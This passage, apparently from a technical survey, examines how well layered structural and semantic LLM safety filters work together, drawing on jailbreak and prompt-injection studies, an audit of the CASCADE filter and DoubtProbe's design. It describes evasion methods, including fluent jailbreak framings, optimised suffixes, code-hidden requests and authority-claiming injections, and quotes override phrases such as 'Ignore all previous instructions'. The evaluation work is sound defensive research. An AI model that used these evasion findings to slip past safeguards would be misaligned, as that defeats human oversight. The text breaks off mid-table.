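*Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that detectors with different mechanisms force an attacker to evade several signals at once, which is harder than evading a stronger version of one. Yin and colleagues designed DoubtProbe's two branches to complement each other in this way. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, note that practical guides recommend layering on the grounds that different defences probably make uncorrelated mistakes, but found no earlier work that measured the correlation for any pair of LLM safeguards.

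Suppose half the attacks are in ordinary prose and half are encoded or garbled. The structural filter does badly on the prose attacks, and the semantic filter does worse on the encoded or garbled ones. Within each half, the two filters' misses are independent of each other.

| | Structural filter misses | Semantic filter misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 78% | 5% | 3.9% |
| Encoded or garbled | 2% | 25% | 0.5% |
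| All attacks | 40% | 15% | 2.2% |

The overall miss rates are the same as before, but only 2.2 percent of attacks get past both filters, compared with 6 percent if the misses were independent overall. The phi coefficient between the two filters' misses is about −0.22. Combining a structural filter with a semantic one can therefore stop more attacks than independence would predict.

The result assumes that attacks that are hard for one filter are easy for the other. Suppose instead that half the attacks are easy for both filters and half are hard for both. The structural filter misses 10 percent of the easy attacks and 70 percent of the hard ones, and the semantic filter misses 2 percent of the easy attacks and 28 percent of the hard ones. Their overall miss rates are still 40 and 15 percent, but 9.9 percent of attacks get past both. Filters that work in completely different ways could still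 miss this many of the same attacks.

A builder therefore can't use the filters' designs alone to predict how much the second one will add. The same two filters can go from complementary to redundant if attackers switch from encoded requests to fluent role-plays.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced this question long before LLMs existed. In N-version programming, which *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) credits to Chen and Avizienis, several teams separately write the same program, and the system uses the majority output. If the programs fail independently, the majority should almost never be wrong.

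Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a simple missile-defence program and told them not to discuss it with each other. They ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had passed several million tests.

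The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't always true at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another. The first program failed on all 37 of those inputs, yet phi for the two sets of failures is only about 0.40 because one set is so much larger.

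Supporters of N-version programming objected that a more rigorous development process would have prevented most of these faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that a NASA-led group had found the same result with 20 programs developed through a process closely related to one the critics had used. They also found that programs can fail together because of apparently unrelated mistakes in different parts of the code. Filters with different rules or training data can therefore still miss the same inputs.

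Redundancy removed most failures in the experiment. The average program failed on 0.07 percent of inputs, while the average vote among three programs failed on 0.004 percent. A calculation that assumed the programs failed independently would have predicted an even lower failure rate.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. For LLM filters, the equivalent would be a harmful request that is written in ordinary prose and includes a plausible, innocent reason for asking.

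### When two filters use the same signal

Filters can also overlap because they respond to the same features of a prompt, as a phrase list and a word-counting classifier do. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven trained injection classifiers on legal contracts, where one party might plant instructions for the other party's AI reviewer. They wrote 504 sentences that varied in both request and wording.

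A prompt's wording usually affected the classifiers' results much more than the request itself did. Putting "Ignore all previous instructions" before a sentence raised the average score given by the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 from 0.04 to 0.94. One of the eleven classifiers flagged harmful instructions 28 percentage points more often than similarly worded harmless ones, but the difference was under 14 points for the other ten. Among general-purpose language models given written instructions, the difference was 94 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 98 points for Claude Opus 4.8.

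A phrase list that includes "ignore all previous instructions" might therefore add little to one of these classifiers. An LLM judge would probably complement the list better. Heimann and colleagues did not measure the overlap between filters, so this is only a reasonable guess.

They also found attacks that nearly every classifier missed. Three of their planted passages made assertions or claimed authority instead of openly directing the review. Two classifiers flagged almost every ordinary contract, so they were useless for this comparison. Of the other nine, one caught a single passage and eight missed all three, even when the passages were tested without a contract around them. Combining those eight would therefore not have caught any of the three.

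### Seven safeguards for one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed made the most detailed measurement of overlap for jailbreaks, testing seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model with weak safety training. The structural safeguards are a perplexity filter that checks short windows of text and a statistic that detects unusual tokens. The semantic one is a guard model with 8 billion parameters. Two linear probes read Vicuna's internal activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer. The other two safeguards are a system prompt that encourages refusal and a vote over altered copies of the prompt, as in SmoothLLM.

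Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated search separately against each safeguard, three times each. For each of 100 harmful requests, the search used knowledge of the safeguard to look for a combination of fluent framing sentences that would get past it and make Vicuna comply.

The seven safeguards form 21 pairs. Each safeguard faced different prompts, so a pair's phi measures whether attacks on the same *requests* succeed against both safeguards, not whether both miss the same *prompt*. Phi could be high even if each safeguard would block the prompts that got past the other.

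Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so attack results would agree to some extent even without safeguards. To measure this, Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the search three times on the unprotected model. Phi between pairs of these runs averaged 0.620 and ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. They call this the null and use it as the level that a pair of safeguards must exceed.

No pair clearly exceeded the null. For the 15 pairs without the guard model, phi ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five pairs exceeded the null, but by at most 0.026, which is tiny compared with the median width of the 95 percent intervals for all the pairs, 0.343.

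Much of the agreement came from differences in difficulty between requests. Controlling for how often each request succeeded on the unprotected model reduced the average phi for the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71 percent. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the drop was 34 percent, so the effect of difficulty varies between models. The comparison with the null was uninformative for Llama-2, because attacks rarely succeeded and the null ranged from 0.171 to 0.504.

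Alotaibi and Ahmed find that two protected runs agree about as much as two unprotected ones, and conclude that they can't attribute the agreement to the particular pairing of safeguards. This negative result does not establish that the safeguards are independent, since independent safeguards would have a phi near 0 and most of these pairs were near 0.6.

Agreement is also likely when a safeguard does almost nothing, because testing it is nearly the same as testing the unprotected model again. The attack success rate (ASR) was 74 percent with no safeguard and between 72 and 75 percent with five of the seven safeguards. The study therefore provides little evidence about how much two *effective* filters would overlap.

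### The guard model's dominance

The guard model reduced the ASR from 74 to 3 percent. The vote over altered copies, the only other safeguard with a clear effect, reduced the ASR to 65 percent.

Phi between the guard model and the other safeguards ranged from 0.014 to 0.110, close to the zero expected if they were independent. The highest value was for the perplexity filter, and it is the maximum possible when one ASR is 3 percent and the other is 72 percent. This implies that every request that succeeded against the guard model also succeeded against the perplexity filter, so the low phi is no evidence that the filter would add anything. However, only nine of 300 attempts succeeded against the guard model, and if the two safeguards were independent, all nine would also succeed against the filter about one time in twenty.

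The share of prompts each filter blocked is more useful for judging how much a structural filter adds to a semantic one. The two attacks in the table are the fluent prompts from the search and prompts with a single fixed suffix of optimised tokens.

| Attack | Perplexity filter blocks | Guard model blocks | Gain from adding the perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent framing | 0% | 96% | None |
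| Optimised suffix | 100% | 98% | 2 percentage points |

The perplexity filter's conditional miss rate is 100 percent on the fluent prompts and zero on the suffix prompts. Even on the suffix prompts, the gain is small because the guard model misses so few of them. The same structural filter could add much more to a weaker semantic filter.

The guard model was less effective against another attack, in which a language model reads each reply and rewrites its own prompt. The ASR was 19 percent, even though this attack typically tried only 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the search. A better structural filter might help with the attacks that get through, but the perplexity filter probably wouldn't, because the ASR for this attack was 24 percent with that filter alone and 22 percent with no protection.

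### Predictions and the assembled system

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested whether results for individual safeguards predict how well a combination works. They left out the guard model, since it would hide the effect of the others, and counted the requests that had succeeded against every one of the remaining six when each was tested alone. This predicted an ASR of 47 percent, but when they attacked the six together, the ASR was 57 percent. The best of the six alone had an ASR of 65 percent, so combining them lowered it by 8 percentage points, less than half of the predicted 18.

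Four pairs of filters were also attacked, and none had a lower attack success rate than its stronger member alone. The rate was 72 percent for the perplexity filter, both alone and paired with the token statistic.

The prediction for harmless prompts was also too optimistic. Based on their individual results, the seven safeguards together should have refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

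This result can exceed the upper bound for the OR rule because the bound applies only to filters that do nothing but allow or block. The system prompt and the vote over altered copies change what the model reads, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. Two pure filters don't have this problem, provided that neither alters the text before the other reads it.

### Rules and judges for agent actions

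*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) offers better evidence that structural and semantic filters can miss different things. It evaluates checks on agents' actions, such as shell commands, rather than filters on prompts. Commands often contain literal details such as file paths and web addresses, so pattern matching may work better on them than on requests in ordinary prose. The study did not include actions adapted to evade the checks.

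The structural layer consists of 174 regular expressions. The semantic layers are four LLM judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Yang ran all five on 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should be blocked. In the figures below, a referral to a human counts as a miss.

Opus missed 61 of the 560 harmful actions. The study's counts give the following conditional miss rates for a layer added to Opus.

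| Added layer | Miss rate on all 560 actions | Miss rate on the 61 that Opus missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 14% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 44% |
| Haiku | 14% | 57% |
| Sonnet | 19% | 87% |

The rules did about as well on the actions that Opus missed as on the rest, while the other judges did much worse on the actions it missed. Haiku and the rules are about equally accurate overall, but adding the rules to Opus would catch 54 more actions, while adding Haiku would catch only 26 more.

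The other pairs followed the same pattern. The four pairs that combined rules with a judge had a median phi of 0.014 (range −0.025 to 0.051), while the six pairs of judges had a median of 0.430 (range 0.328 to 0.603).

Yang also converts each pair's results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln j}{\ln \sqrt{m_1 m_2}}$$

Two independent layers score 2. In the running example, layers with a phi of 0.3 score 1.55, and layers that overlap completely score 1.35. For the pairs in this study, complete overlap would give a score between 1.01 and 1.17.

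| Pair | Both miss, out of 560 | Equivalent layers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 10 | 1.88 | 1.60–2.22 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 1.86 | 1.60–2.16 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.75–2.53 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 14 | 2.03 | 1.75–2.36 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 31 | 1.34 | 1.18–1.52 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 27 | 1.34 | 1.18–1.52 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 1.44 | 1.27–1.63 |
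| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 1.32 | 1.17–1.48 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 52 | 1.30 | 1.16–1.46 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 1.22 | 1.09–1.36 |

Every pair that includes the rules scores higher than every pair of judges. Among the judge pairs, only GPT-5.5 and Sonnet have an interval that overlaps those of any rule pairs, and it overlaps two of them slightly. The separation is less clear if referrals count as catches, because GPT-5.5 then misses only eight actions. The separation also depends on pooling three collections of actions, since the intervals overlap within each collection.

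Using judges from different companies did not solve the problem. Yang tested a DeepSeek judge on two of the collections, and it scored between 1.26 and 1.34 when paired with the other judges and 1.83 when paired with the rules.

The results for Opus mix two versions of the model, because the service substituted Claude Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches. This probably matters little here, since phi between the rules and Opus was close to zero for both versions.

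### Why independence remains unproven

Yang planned a test of whether the rules' misses were independent of each judge's. It used the odds ratio, which is the odds that the rules miss when the judge misses, divided by the odds that they miss when the judge doesn't. A ratio of 1 means independence, and the test required evidence that the ratio was between 0.5 and 2. No pair passed after correction for multiple tests. Haiku's 90 percent interval, for example, was 0.81 to 2.61, so the data are compatible with both independence and a substantial overlap in misses.

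Accurate layers rarely miss the same action, so there are few joint misses to count. The rules and Opus had seven, which is too few for a precise estimate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, made a similar argument about safety-critical software, where failures are so rare that experiments can't justify assuming independence. A builder can still use a pair like this, but should rely on the measured number of joint misses and its uncertainty interval instead of multiplying the two miss rates.

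Another concern is that all three test collections came from the project that wrote the rules. When Yang ran the rules and three judges on 558 risky command-line scripts from another team, the rules missed 431 and each judge missed between 336 and 407. The overlap between the rules' misses and each judge's was roughly midway between the level expected from independence and complete overlap, and much of it came from scripts that were hard for every layer. The judges' misses overlapped even more with each other. Rules therefore still seem to complement a judge better than another judge does, but the advantage may be much smaller on unfamiliar attacks.

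### Accuracy alone and added recall

A filter's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to other filters. Yang formed every set of three judges and counted the harmful actions that all three missed but another layer caught. The rules caught between 17 and 28, depending on the set. A fourth judge caught between 0 and 13, despite being about as accurate overall as the rules. Even a list of 50 patterns that missed 86 percent of harmful actions caught two or three for each set.

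Improving a filter doesn't necessarily improve the combination. Adding rules for cloud systems reduced the structural filter's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, but caught no additional action that any set of three judges had missed. Nearly all the actions the new rules caught were already blocked by every judge. A builder should therefore write new rules for the attacks that get past the semantic filter, even if other rules would raise the structural filter's recall more.

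## Designing a fair comparison with a single filter

A combined filter is better than a single one if it catches more attacks while rejecting the same share of harmless prompts, known as the false-positive rate (FPR). To test this, an evaluator runs the structural filter, the semantic filter and the combination on the same set of prompts, which had not been used to build or tune any of them. The evaluator keeps the code, models and patterns fixed and adjusts only the thresholds, so that all three have the same FPR. The evaluator then reports recall for each type of attack, with uncertainty intervals, along with the delay and the share of prompts referred to a person.

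### Running each filter alone

In the running example, the OR rule catches 94 percent of attacks if the filters' errors are independent. That is 34 percentage points more than the structural filter alone, but only 9 points more than the semantic filter alone. A study that compares the combination only with the structural filter therefore greatly overstates the benefit for someone who already has a semantic filter.

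If the structural filter also decodes hidden text before the semantic filter reads it, it helps to add a fourth run that uses the decoder and the semantic filter but not the structural filter's verdicts. Otherwise, the structural filter's patterns may get credit for attacks that the semantic filter caught only because the decoder made them readable.

For an OR rule or a weighted score, the evaluator can run each filter once, record every score, and calculate the combinations afterwards. When testing a cascade, the evaluator should also run the second filter, which uses more compute, on the prompts the first filter would have decided by itself. To measure timing, the evaluator still needs a separate run of the cascade as it will operate in service.

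### Choosing prompts that neither filter has seen

Many published scores come from text that resembles a filter's training data. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen injection detectors on several public benchmarks. One of them, PIGuard, gives the same scores as Li and Liu's InjecGuard, and its published training data contains 1,116 texts from the BIPIA benchmark. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, PIGuard caught 95 percent of the attacks in BIPIA but 2 percent of those in AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks.

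The 95 percent figure already excludes the attack strings in PIGuard's training data, and including them would raise it only to 98 percent. Removing these exact copies did not solve the problem, because the remaining attacks came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of email, table and code. The test should therefore exclude exact copies and also draw its prompts from a different source than the training data.

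*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used 18 datasets to compare two ways of testing detectors that read a model's internal activations. Ordinary cross-validation trains on part of every dataset, while the other test leaves one whole dataset out of training. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher.

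Overlap between the test set and the material used to build a filter can bias the comparison toward that filter. If the test resembles the semantic filter's training data, the semantic filter performs better in the test than it will in deployment, and the structural filter seems to add little. If a developer wrote the structural filter's patterns after reading the test attacks, the test overstates how much the structural filter adds.

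### Comparing at the same false-positive rate

If the two filters' errors are independent, the OR rule in the example has an FPR of about 5 percent, while the semantic filter alone has 3 percent. The combination's 9-point advantage in recall is therefore not a fair measure of its benefit, because the semantic filter would also catch more attacks if the builder let it reject 5 percent of harmless prompts.

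The evaluator should loosen the semantic filter's threshold until its false positive rate reaches 5 percent, the same as the combination's, and measure its recall again. If the filter's recall rises from 85 to 91 percent, the combination's recall of 94 percent is a real advantage of 3 points. If it rises to 95 percent, the semantic filter alone is better.

For a service that can tolerate an FPR of only 3 percent, the builder can use the stricter settings described earlier, with FPRs of 1 and 2 percent. Suppose the structural filter then catches 50 percent of attacks and the semantic filter catches 80 percent. If their errors are independent, together they catch 90 percent of attacks with a combined FPR of just under 3 percent.

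| Comparison | Semantic filter alone | Combination | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal FPRs (3% and 5%) | 85% | 94% | 9 points |
| Both at 5% | 91% | 94% | 3 points |
| Both at 3% | 85% | 90% | 5 points |

The effect can be much larger in practice. On AgentDojo, Liu found that PIGuard caught nearly three-quarters of attacks at its default threshold, where its FPR was 20 percent, but 2 percent of attacks at an FPR of 1 percent. *PromptShield* (2025) reports a smaller drop for Meta's Prompt Guard, from 22.8 percent of attacks caught at an FPR of 2.9 percent to 12.8 percent at an FPR of at most 1 percent.

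For an OR rule with *k* filters, two common choices for each filter's FPR are

$$\frac{\alpha}{k} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/k}$$

where α is the target for the combination. The left-hand formula, the Bonferroni correction, works however the false alarms overlap. The right-hand one, the Šidák correction, assumes that they are independent. For two filters and a target of 5 percent, they give 2.5 and 2.53 percent, so there is little reason to risk the assumption.

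In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), three detection signals, each set to an FPR of 5 percent, had a combined FPR of about 14 percent under an OR rule without a correction. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) found that the best pair of classifiers detected 48 of 49 test cases, compared with 46 for the best single classifier. But the paper kept the thresholds the same when adding the second classifier, so it treats this gain as an upper bound.

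If the filters flag some of the same harmless prompts, the corrected combination's false positive rate (FPR) will fall below its target. The evaluator can then loosen the thresholds slightly, or divide the false-positive allowance unequally between the filters. Many pairs of thresholds give the same FPR, but some have higher recall than others.

### Fixing the thresholds before the test

Choosing these thresholds on the test set gives the combination an advantage, because it has at least two thresholds to fit to the data while a single filter has one. The evaluator should therefore choose all thresholds on a separate tuning set, freeze them, and report the FPR each filter actually reaches on the test prompts.

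Picking the best single filter on the test set would unfairly favor that filter. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, made this mistake in an earlier analysis and corrected it by choosing the single detector and all thresholds using only the training data. In the corrected analysis, the single detector classified 96.4 percent of held-out images correctly, and the combination 95.1 percent. The combination was more accurate in another of the paper's tests, on images closer to the training data.

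A published threshold may be useless even for another classifier of the same type. *PIDS-Bench* trained DeBERTa with five different random seeds and chose the best threshold for each run on tuning data. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the F1 scores barely differed. An evaluator who retrains a filter has to choose its threshold again, and should repeat the comparison for several training runs.

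### Measuring uncertainty

Matching FPRs requires many harmless prompts. If a filter flags 50 out of 1,000, its measured FPR is 5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3.8 to 6.5 percent. Two filters with a measured FPR of 5 percent might therefore have noticeably different FPRs in deployment.

Because each filter reads the same attacks, the evaluator can compare recall with McNemar's test, which uses only the attacks on which the filters disagree. Suppose that, at equal FPRs, the combination catches 940 of 1,000 attacks and the semantic filter catches 910. The combination may still miss some attacks that the semantic filter catches alone, since its semantic threshold is stricter. Let *b* be the number that only the combination catches, and *c* the number that only the semantic filter catches. If *b* is 45 and *c* is 15, then

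$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-1)^2}{60} \approx 14$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.0002. With only 100 attacks, the same recalls might come from a split of 5 to 2. An exact version of the test then gives a p-value of 0.45, so the evaluator could not tell whether the combination was better at all.

These calculations assume independent prompts. Ten paraphrases of one attack give less information than ten separate attacks, so the evaluator should keep them in one group. A group bootstrap repeatedly draws whole groups at random with replacement, recalculates the recall for each sample, and takes the interval from the spread of the results.

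### Reporting attack types and costs

Overall recall can hide the attacks for which a second filter is useful. On BIPIA, Liu found that a small classifier called Sheltron caught 57 percent of attacks and a general-purpose language model acting as a judge caught 15 percent, each at a false positive rate of 1 percent. But the judge did better on one group of attacks planted in code, catching 61 percent to Sheltron's 16 percent. For attacks that change how an assistant answers the user's own question, Sheltron caught 87 percent and the judge 1 percent.

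For agents, the evaluator should also count blocked tasks. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 30 percent of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo. Because a task usually needs several outputs, these false alarms would have stopped 69 percent of tasks. A comparison on fixed prompts like AgentDojo's overstates recall against attackers who adapt to the filter.

### CASCADE and its corrections

CASCADE, the layered filter that referred most of its test traffic to people, shows how a comparison can go wrong. It protects systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Its developers, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, audited their own work, released the filter's decision on every record, and corrected two earlier versions of the paper. Few developers publish enough detail for anyone to find such faults.

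The test set has 5,000 records, of which 3,479 are attacks and 1,521 are harmless. A rule engine with 93 patterns had a recall of 61.05 percent and a false positive rate of 6.05 percent. The pipeline, which adds an embedding comparison to a set of rules, had a recall of 94.77 percent and a false positive rate of 11.70 percent.

The paper's first version reported the 61.05 percent as the whole system's result. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reran the code, they found that it came from the rules alone. The first version also claimed a large improvement over another defence with a reported FPR of 91 to 97 percent. Those figures were actually the shares of *harmless* requests that the other defence had let through, but an early version of the other paper had put them under the wrong heading.

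The second version presented the results as an ablation in which the embedding comparison accounted for almost all of the detection. The current version withdraws this claim because the rules-only run used a different rule engine from the one inside the pipeline. The difference was not apparent from the names or documentation. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found it by comparing the two sets of rule verdicts record by record.

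The pipeline's own rule module had a false positive rate of 52.66 percent, compared with 11.70 percent for the whole pipeline. The later stages therefore mainly removed false positives and added a smaller number of detections. The increase from 61.05 to 94.77 percent reflects both the different rules and the later stages.

The comparison also has no run with the semantic filter (the embedding check) alone, so it can't establish whether the rules add anything to that filter. A builder choosing between a semantic and a combined filter needs to know this. Readers can't use the released scores to match the false positive rates afterwards either, because the code adjusts the recorded score relative to its threshold and bases its blocking decision on a different score, which it did not record.

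The released code contains four candidate thresholds, which made it hard to establish which one was in use. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş inferred it from the scores. The code sets some scores to exactly 0.05 or 0.02 below the threshold, and 158 records scored exactly 0.31 while 88 scored exactly 0.34. Both clusters imply a threshold of 0.36. The deployment files specify a different value.

### Templates that gave away the label

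About two-thirds of the records, 3,281 in total, consist of a fixed template with another text inside it. Of the five templates, four are used only for attacks and one only for harmless texts. Each attack template contains its own suspicious phrase, such as "policy override accepted". The harmless template adds only a statement that a user asked for a summary.

A filter can identify most attacks without analyzing the text inside the template. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş wrote a rule that flags any record beginning with one of the four attack templates. It had a recall of 72.84 percent and no false positives, both better than the engine with 93 patterns.

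Most of the texts inside templates also appear in the test set on their own, so the audit could measure how the templates affected flagging. The table gives the percentage of texts flagged with and without the template, based on 747 pairs of harmless records and 2,493 pairs of attacks.

| Filter | Harmless, alone | Harmless, in template | Attack, alone | Attack, in template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
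| Separate rule engine | 5.8 | 5.8 | 42.6 | 67.6 |
| Pipeline's rule module | 6.0 | 100.0 | 43.6 | 97.8 |
| Whole pipeline | 21.2 | 3.2 | 86.0 | 98.0 |

The pipeline's rule module flagged every harmless text in a template, and the later stages cleared nearly all of them. This accounts for the entire fall in the FPR from 52.66 to 11.70 percent. On harmless texts without a template, the later stages raised false alarms from 54 to 154 out of 774. So even the finding that the later stages mainly cleared false alarms depends on how the researchers built the test set.

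Removing templates and duplicates leaves 1,255 distinct texts. On these, the rule engine had a recall of 43.48 percent and an FPR of 6.01 percent, while the pipeline had a recall of 85.84 percent and an FPR of 21.13 percent. These are the most informative figures in the audit, and much less favorable than the headline results, since the pipeline rejects or refers about one harmless text in five.

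The FPRs are still unequal, but a calculation gives a minimum for the rule engine's recall at the higher FPR. If the engine also blocked a random 16 percent of the texts it would otherwise pass, its FPR would reach 21.13 percent and its recall about 53 percent. The pipeline's recall was much higher, so its advantage over the rules is probably real, but an embedding comparison alone might have done just as well.

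These results are probably still too favourable to the pipeline. Its developers had the same 5,000 records available while building it and setting its thresholds. The embedding comparison uses 561 distinct stored texts, and 412 of them appear word for word in the test set. Among attacks without a template, the pipeline caught 92 percent of those that match a stored text and 83 percent of the rest.

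The 5,000 records are also not all independent, because many are duplicates of another text or copies of it in templates. Grouping each text with its duplicates and copies leaves at most 1,286 independent groups. An interval that treats every record as independent is too narrow, so the current version also resamples by group.

### Counting referrals

CASCADE can allow a prompt, block it or refer it to a person, but calculating recall and FPR requires each prompt to count as either blocked or allowed. The pipeline's headline figures count every referral as a block. The table also gives the results with only outright blocks counted. The figures for the version with a language-model review are calculated from the audit's counts.

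| System | Referral counts as | Recall | FPR | Records referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Block | 94.77% | 11.70% | 68.5% |
| Pipeline | Pass | 0.80% | 1.51% | 68.5% |
| Pipeline with review | Block | 94.77% | 11.70% | 38.6% |
| Pipeline with review | Pass | 42.28% | 4.73% | 38.6% |

Without human review, the pipeline denied only 51 of the 5,000 records, while the separate rule engine blocked 2,216. The headline result therefore compares the rules' decisions with decisions that the pipeline mostly left to people. If those people were always right, the pipeline would have a recall of 94.77 percent and an FPR of 1.51 percent, but the study did not measure how accurate or fast they would be.

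The 68.5 percent partly reflects the mix of records, since 70 percent of those in the test set are attacks. The pipeline referred about 10 percent of the harmless records (155 of 1,521), and that rate is a better guide to the workload in a service where attacks are rare.

The documented blocking rule produced some of the 51 denials, but only among the first 48 requests, and identical texts received different verdicts depending on when they arrived. The other denials came from a layer meant to inspect the model's output. In the test, this layer received the start of the input instead and reacted to words such as "password" in the first 100 characters. It caused all 23 of the pipeline's denials of harmless requests.

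### What the language-model review changed

In the optional review, Llama 3 8B judges some of the prompts that the pipeline has referred. It read 1,628 of the 5,000 records. When referrals are counted as blocks, the review did not change recall or FPR.

The review turned 1,492 referrals into denials, 1,443 of which were attacks. This reduced the number of records waiting for a person by 44 percent, but it also raised the number of harmless requests denied without human involvement from 23 to 72.

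The system ignored every "harmless" verdict from the language model, so the model could not clear any false alarms. There were 90 such verdicts, 57 on harmless prompts and 33 on attacks. Accepting them would have reduced the false positive rate from 11.70 to 7.96 percent and recall from 94.77 to 93.82 percent. That seems a good trade for a service where most prompts are harmless. The headline figures stayed the same because of the system's settings, so they are not evidence that a language model has nothing to contribute.

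Each review took 2.5 seconds on average, and the system's throughput fell from 84 requests per second to 1.2. The median delay reflects almost none of this slowdown, because two-thirds of requests skipped the review. It rose only from 12 to 34 milliseconds, while the mean was 834 milliseconds and one request in twenty took more than 3.2 seconds.

The model also gave identical texts different verdicts in 23 of the 360 groups where it reviewed every copy. An evaluator should run such a stage several times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

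### A checklist for evaluators

- Run each filter alone as well as the combination, and check record by record that the filters give the same verdicts in both settings.
- Choose thresholds on separate data, freeze them, and compare recall at the same FPR.
- Report recall and FPR with referrals counted as blocks and again as passes, and give the referral rate for harmless prompts.
- Put attacks and harmless texts in the same neutral templates, and report the results for texts without templates separately.
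- Test a rule that reads only the template. If it catches many attacks with few false positives, the test set gives away the labels.
- Remove test prompts from any database of stored attacks, and keep copies of the same text together when splitting the data or calculating intervals.
- Repeat the test with the prompts in a different order, in case earlier prompts affect later verdicts.
- Report the mean delay and the delay of the slowest 5 percent of requests, along with the median.
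- Release each layer's input, score, threshold and verdict for every record.

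## What published comparisons found when layers were removed

An ablation tests what a layer contributes by removing it and running the same prompts again. Of the five studies compared here, DoubtProbe provides the best evidence about combining structural and semantic filters, because Yin and colleagues ran the two branches separately as well as together. Each branch stopped attacks that the other missed, although some of the reported figures are inconsistent. The other four studies provide less evidence, mostly because they didn't test the two kinds of filter separately or because the first filter left very little for a second one to catch.

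### How DoubtProbe detects a disguised request

An attacker who disguises a harmful request still has to include enough information for the model to work out what to do. DoubtProbe's structural branch checks whether the modules described earlier lose any of that information when they summarise and rebuild the prompt.

The first module fills in a fixed form with the type of task, the user's apparent goal and a list of content blocks. For each block, it gives the type (code, text, constraint or data), a preview and a rough size. It also notes whether the prompt encodes, splits or reassembles any text. Its instructions forbid it from judging whether the request is safe.

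The second module sees only the form, because it could use the original prompt to restore what the form left out. The last module, the comparator, reads the original prompt, the form and the rewritten request. Its instructions are to ignore safety and block the prompt if the rewritten request has lost important code, quoted text, constraints, construction steps or detail.

Yin and colleagues express the idea as a proposition. Let *f* be the step that turns a request *Q* into a form, and let φ(*Q*) be some important detail of the request. If two requests satisfy

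$$f(Q_1) = f(Q_2) \quad \text{but} \quad \phi(Q_1) \neq \phi(Q_2)$$

then no method that sees only the form can guarantee to restore the detail for both. For example, two prompts might each ask the model to finish a program that joins a list of words. The words in one spell out a question about bread, and the words in the other spell out a question about explosives. If the form describes both as "finish a program that joins a list of words", the rewritten requests will be equally vague, and the comparator should notice that the words are missing.

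The proposition is correct, but the defence depends on more than this. The harmless prompt in the example loses as much information as the harmful one, so the loss shows only that the form was too brief for the request. Only a test can show whether harmful prompts usually lose more than harmless ones.

In one published case, a CodeAttack prompt contained a decoding function, a function that loaded a hidden request into a queue, and a call to run the program. The form listed all three blocks, but the rewritten request described them only in general terms. The comparator blocked the prompt because the rewrite had lost the contents of the code, and its stated reason had nothing to do with harm. A programmer who pastes in three functions and asks for help with a bug might be blocked for the same reason. Yin and colleagues measured false positives on 805 general instructions from AlpacaEval and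 775 suspicious-looking but harmless prompts from OR-Bench, but they did not report a separate rate for requests containing code. That rate could be much higher.

The semantic branch is a single module that blocks any prompt that clearly asks for practical help with wrongdoing. DoubtProbe then combines the two branches with an OR rule. According to the main text, the semantic branch judges the original prompt. However, under the instructions in the appendix, it also receives the rewritten request and must block the prompt if the rewriting hides or softens a harmful aim. The two branches are therefore less separate than the design suggests.

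### Results for each branch

Yin and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B as the protected model and ran every module of the defence on it too. They tested 3,672 attack prompts in nine sets, and GPT-4o judged whether each final output was harmful. The average attack success rate (ASR) in the table weights every set equally, so the smallest set, with 82 prompts, counts as much as the largest, with 2,600. The false-positive rate (FPR) is likewise the average for the two harmless sets. All figures are percentages.

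| Version | Average ASR | FPR | DAN | PAIR | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23.7 | 0.1 | 42.8 | 45.1 | 15.2 |
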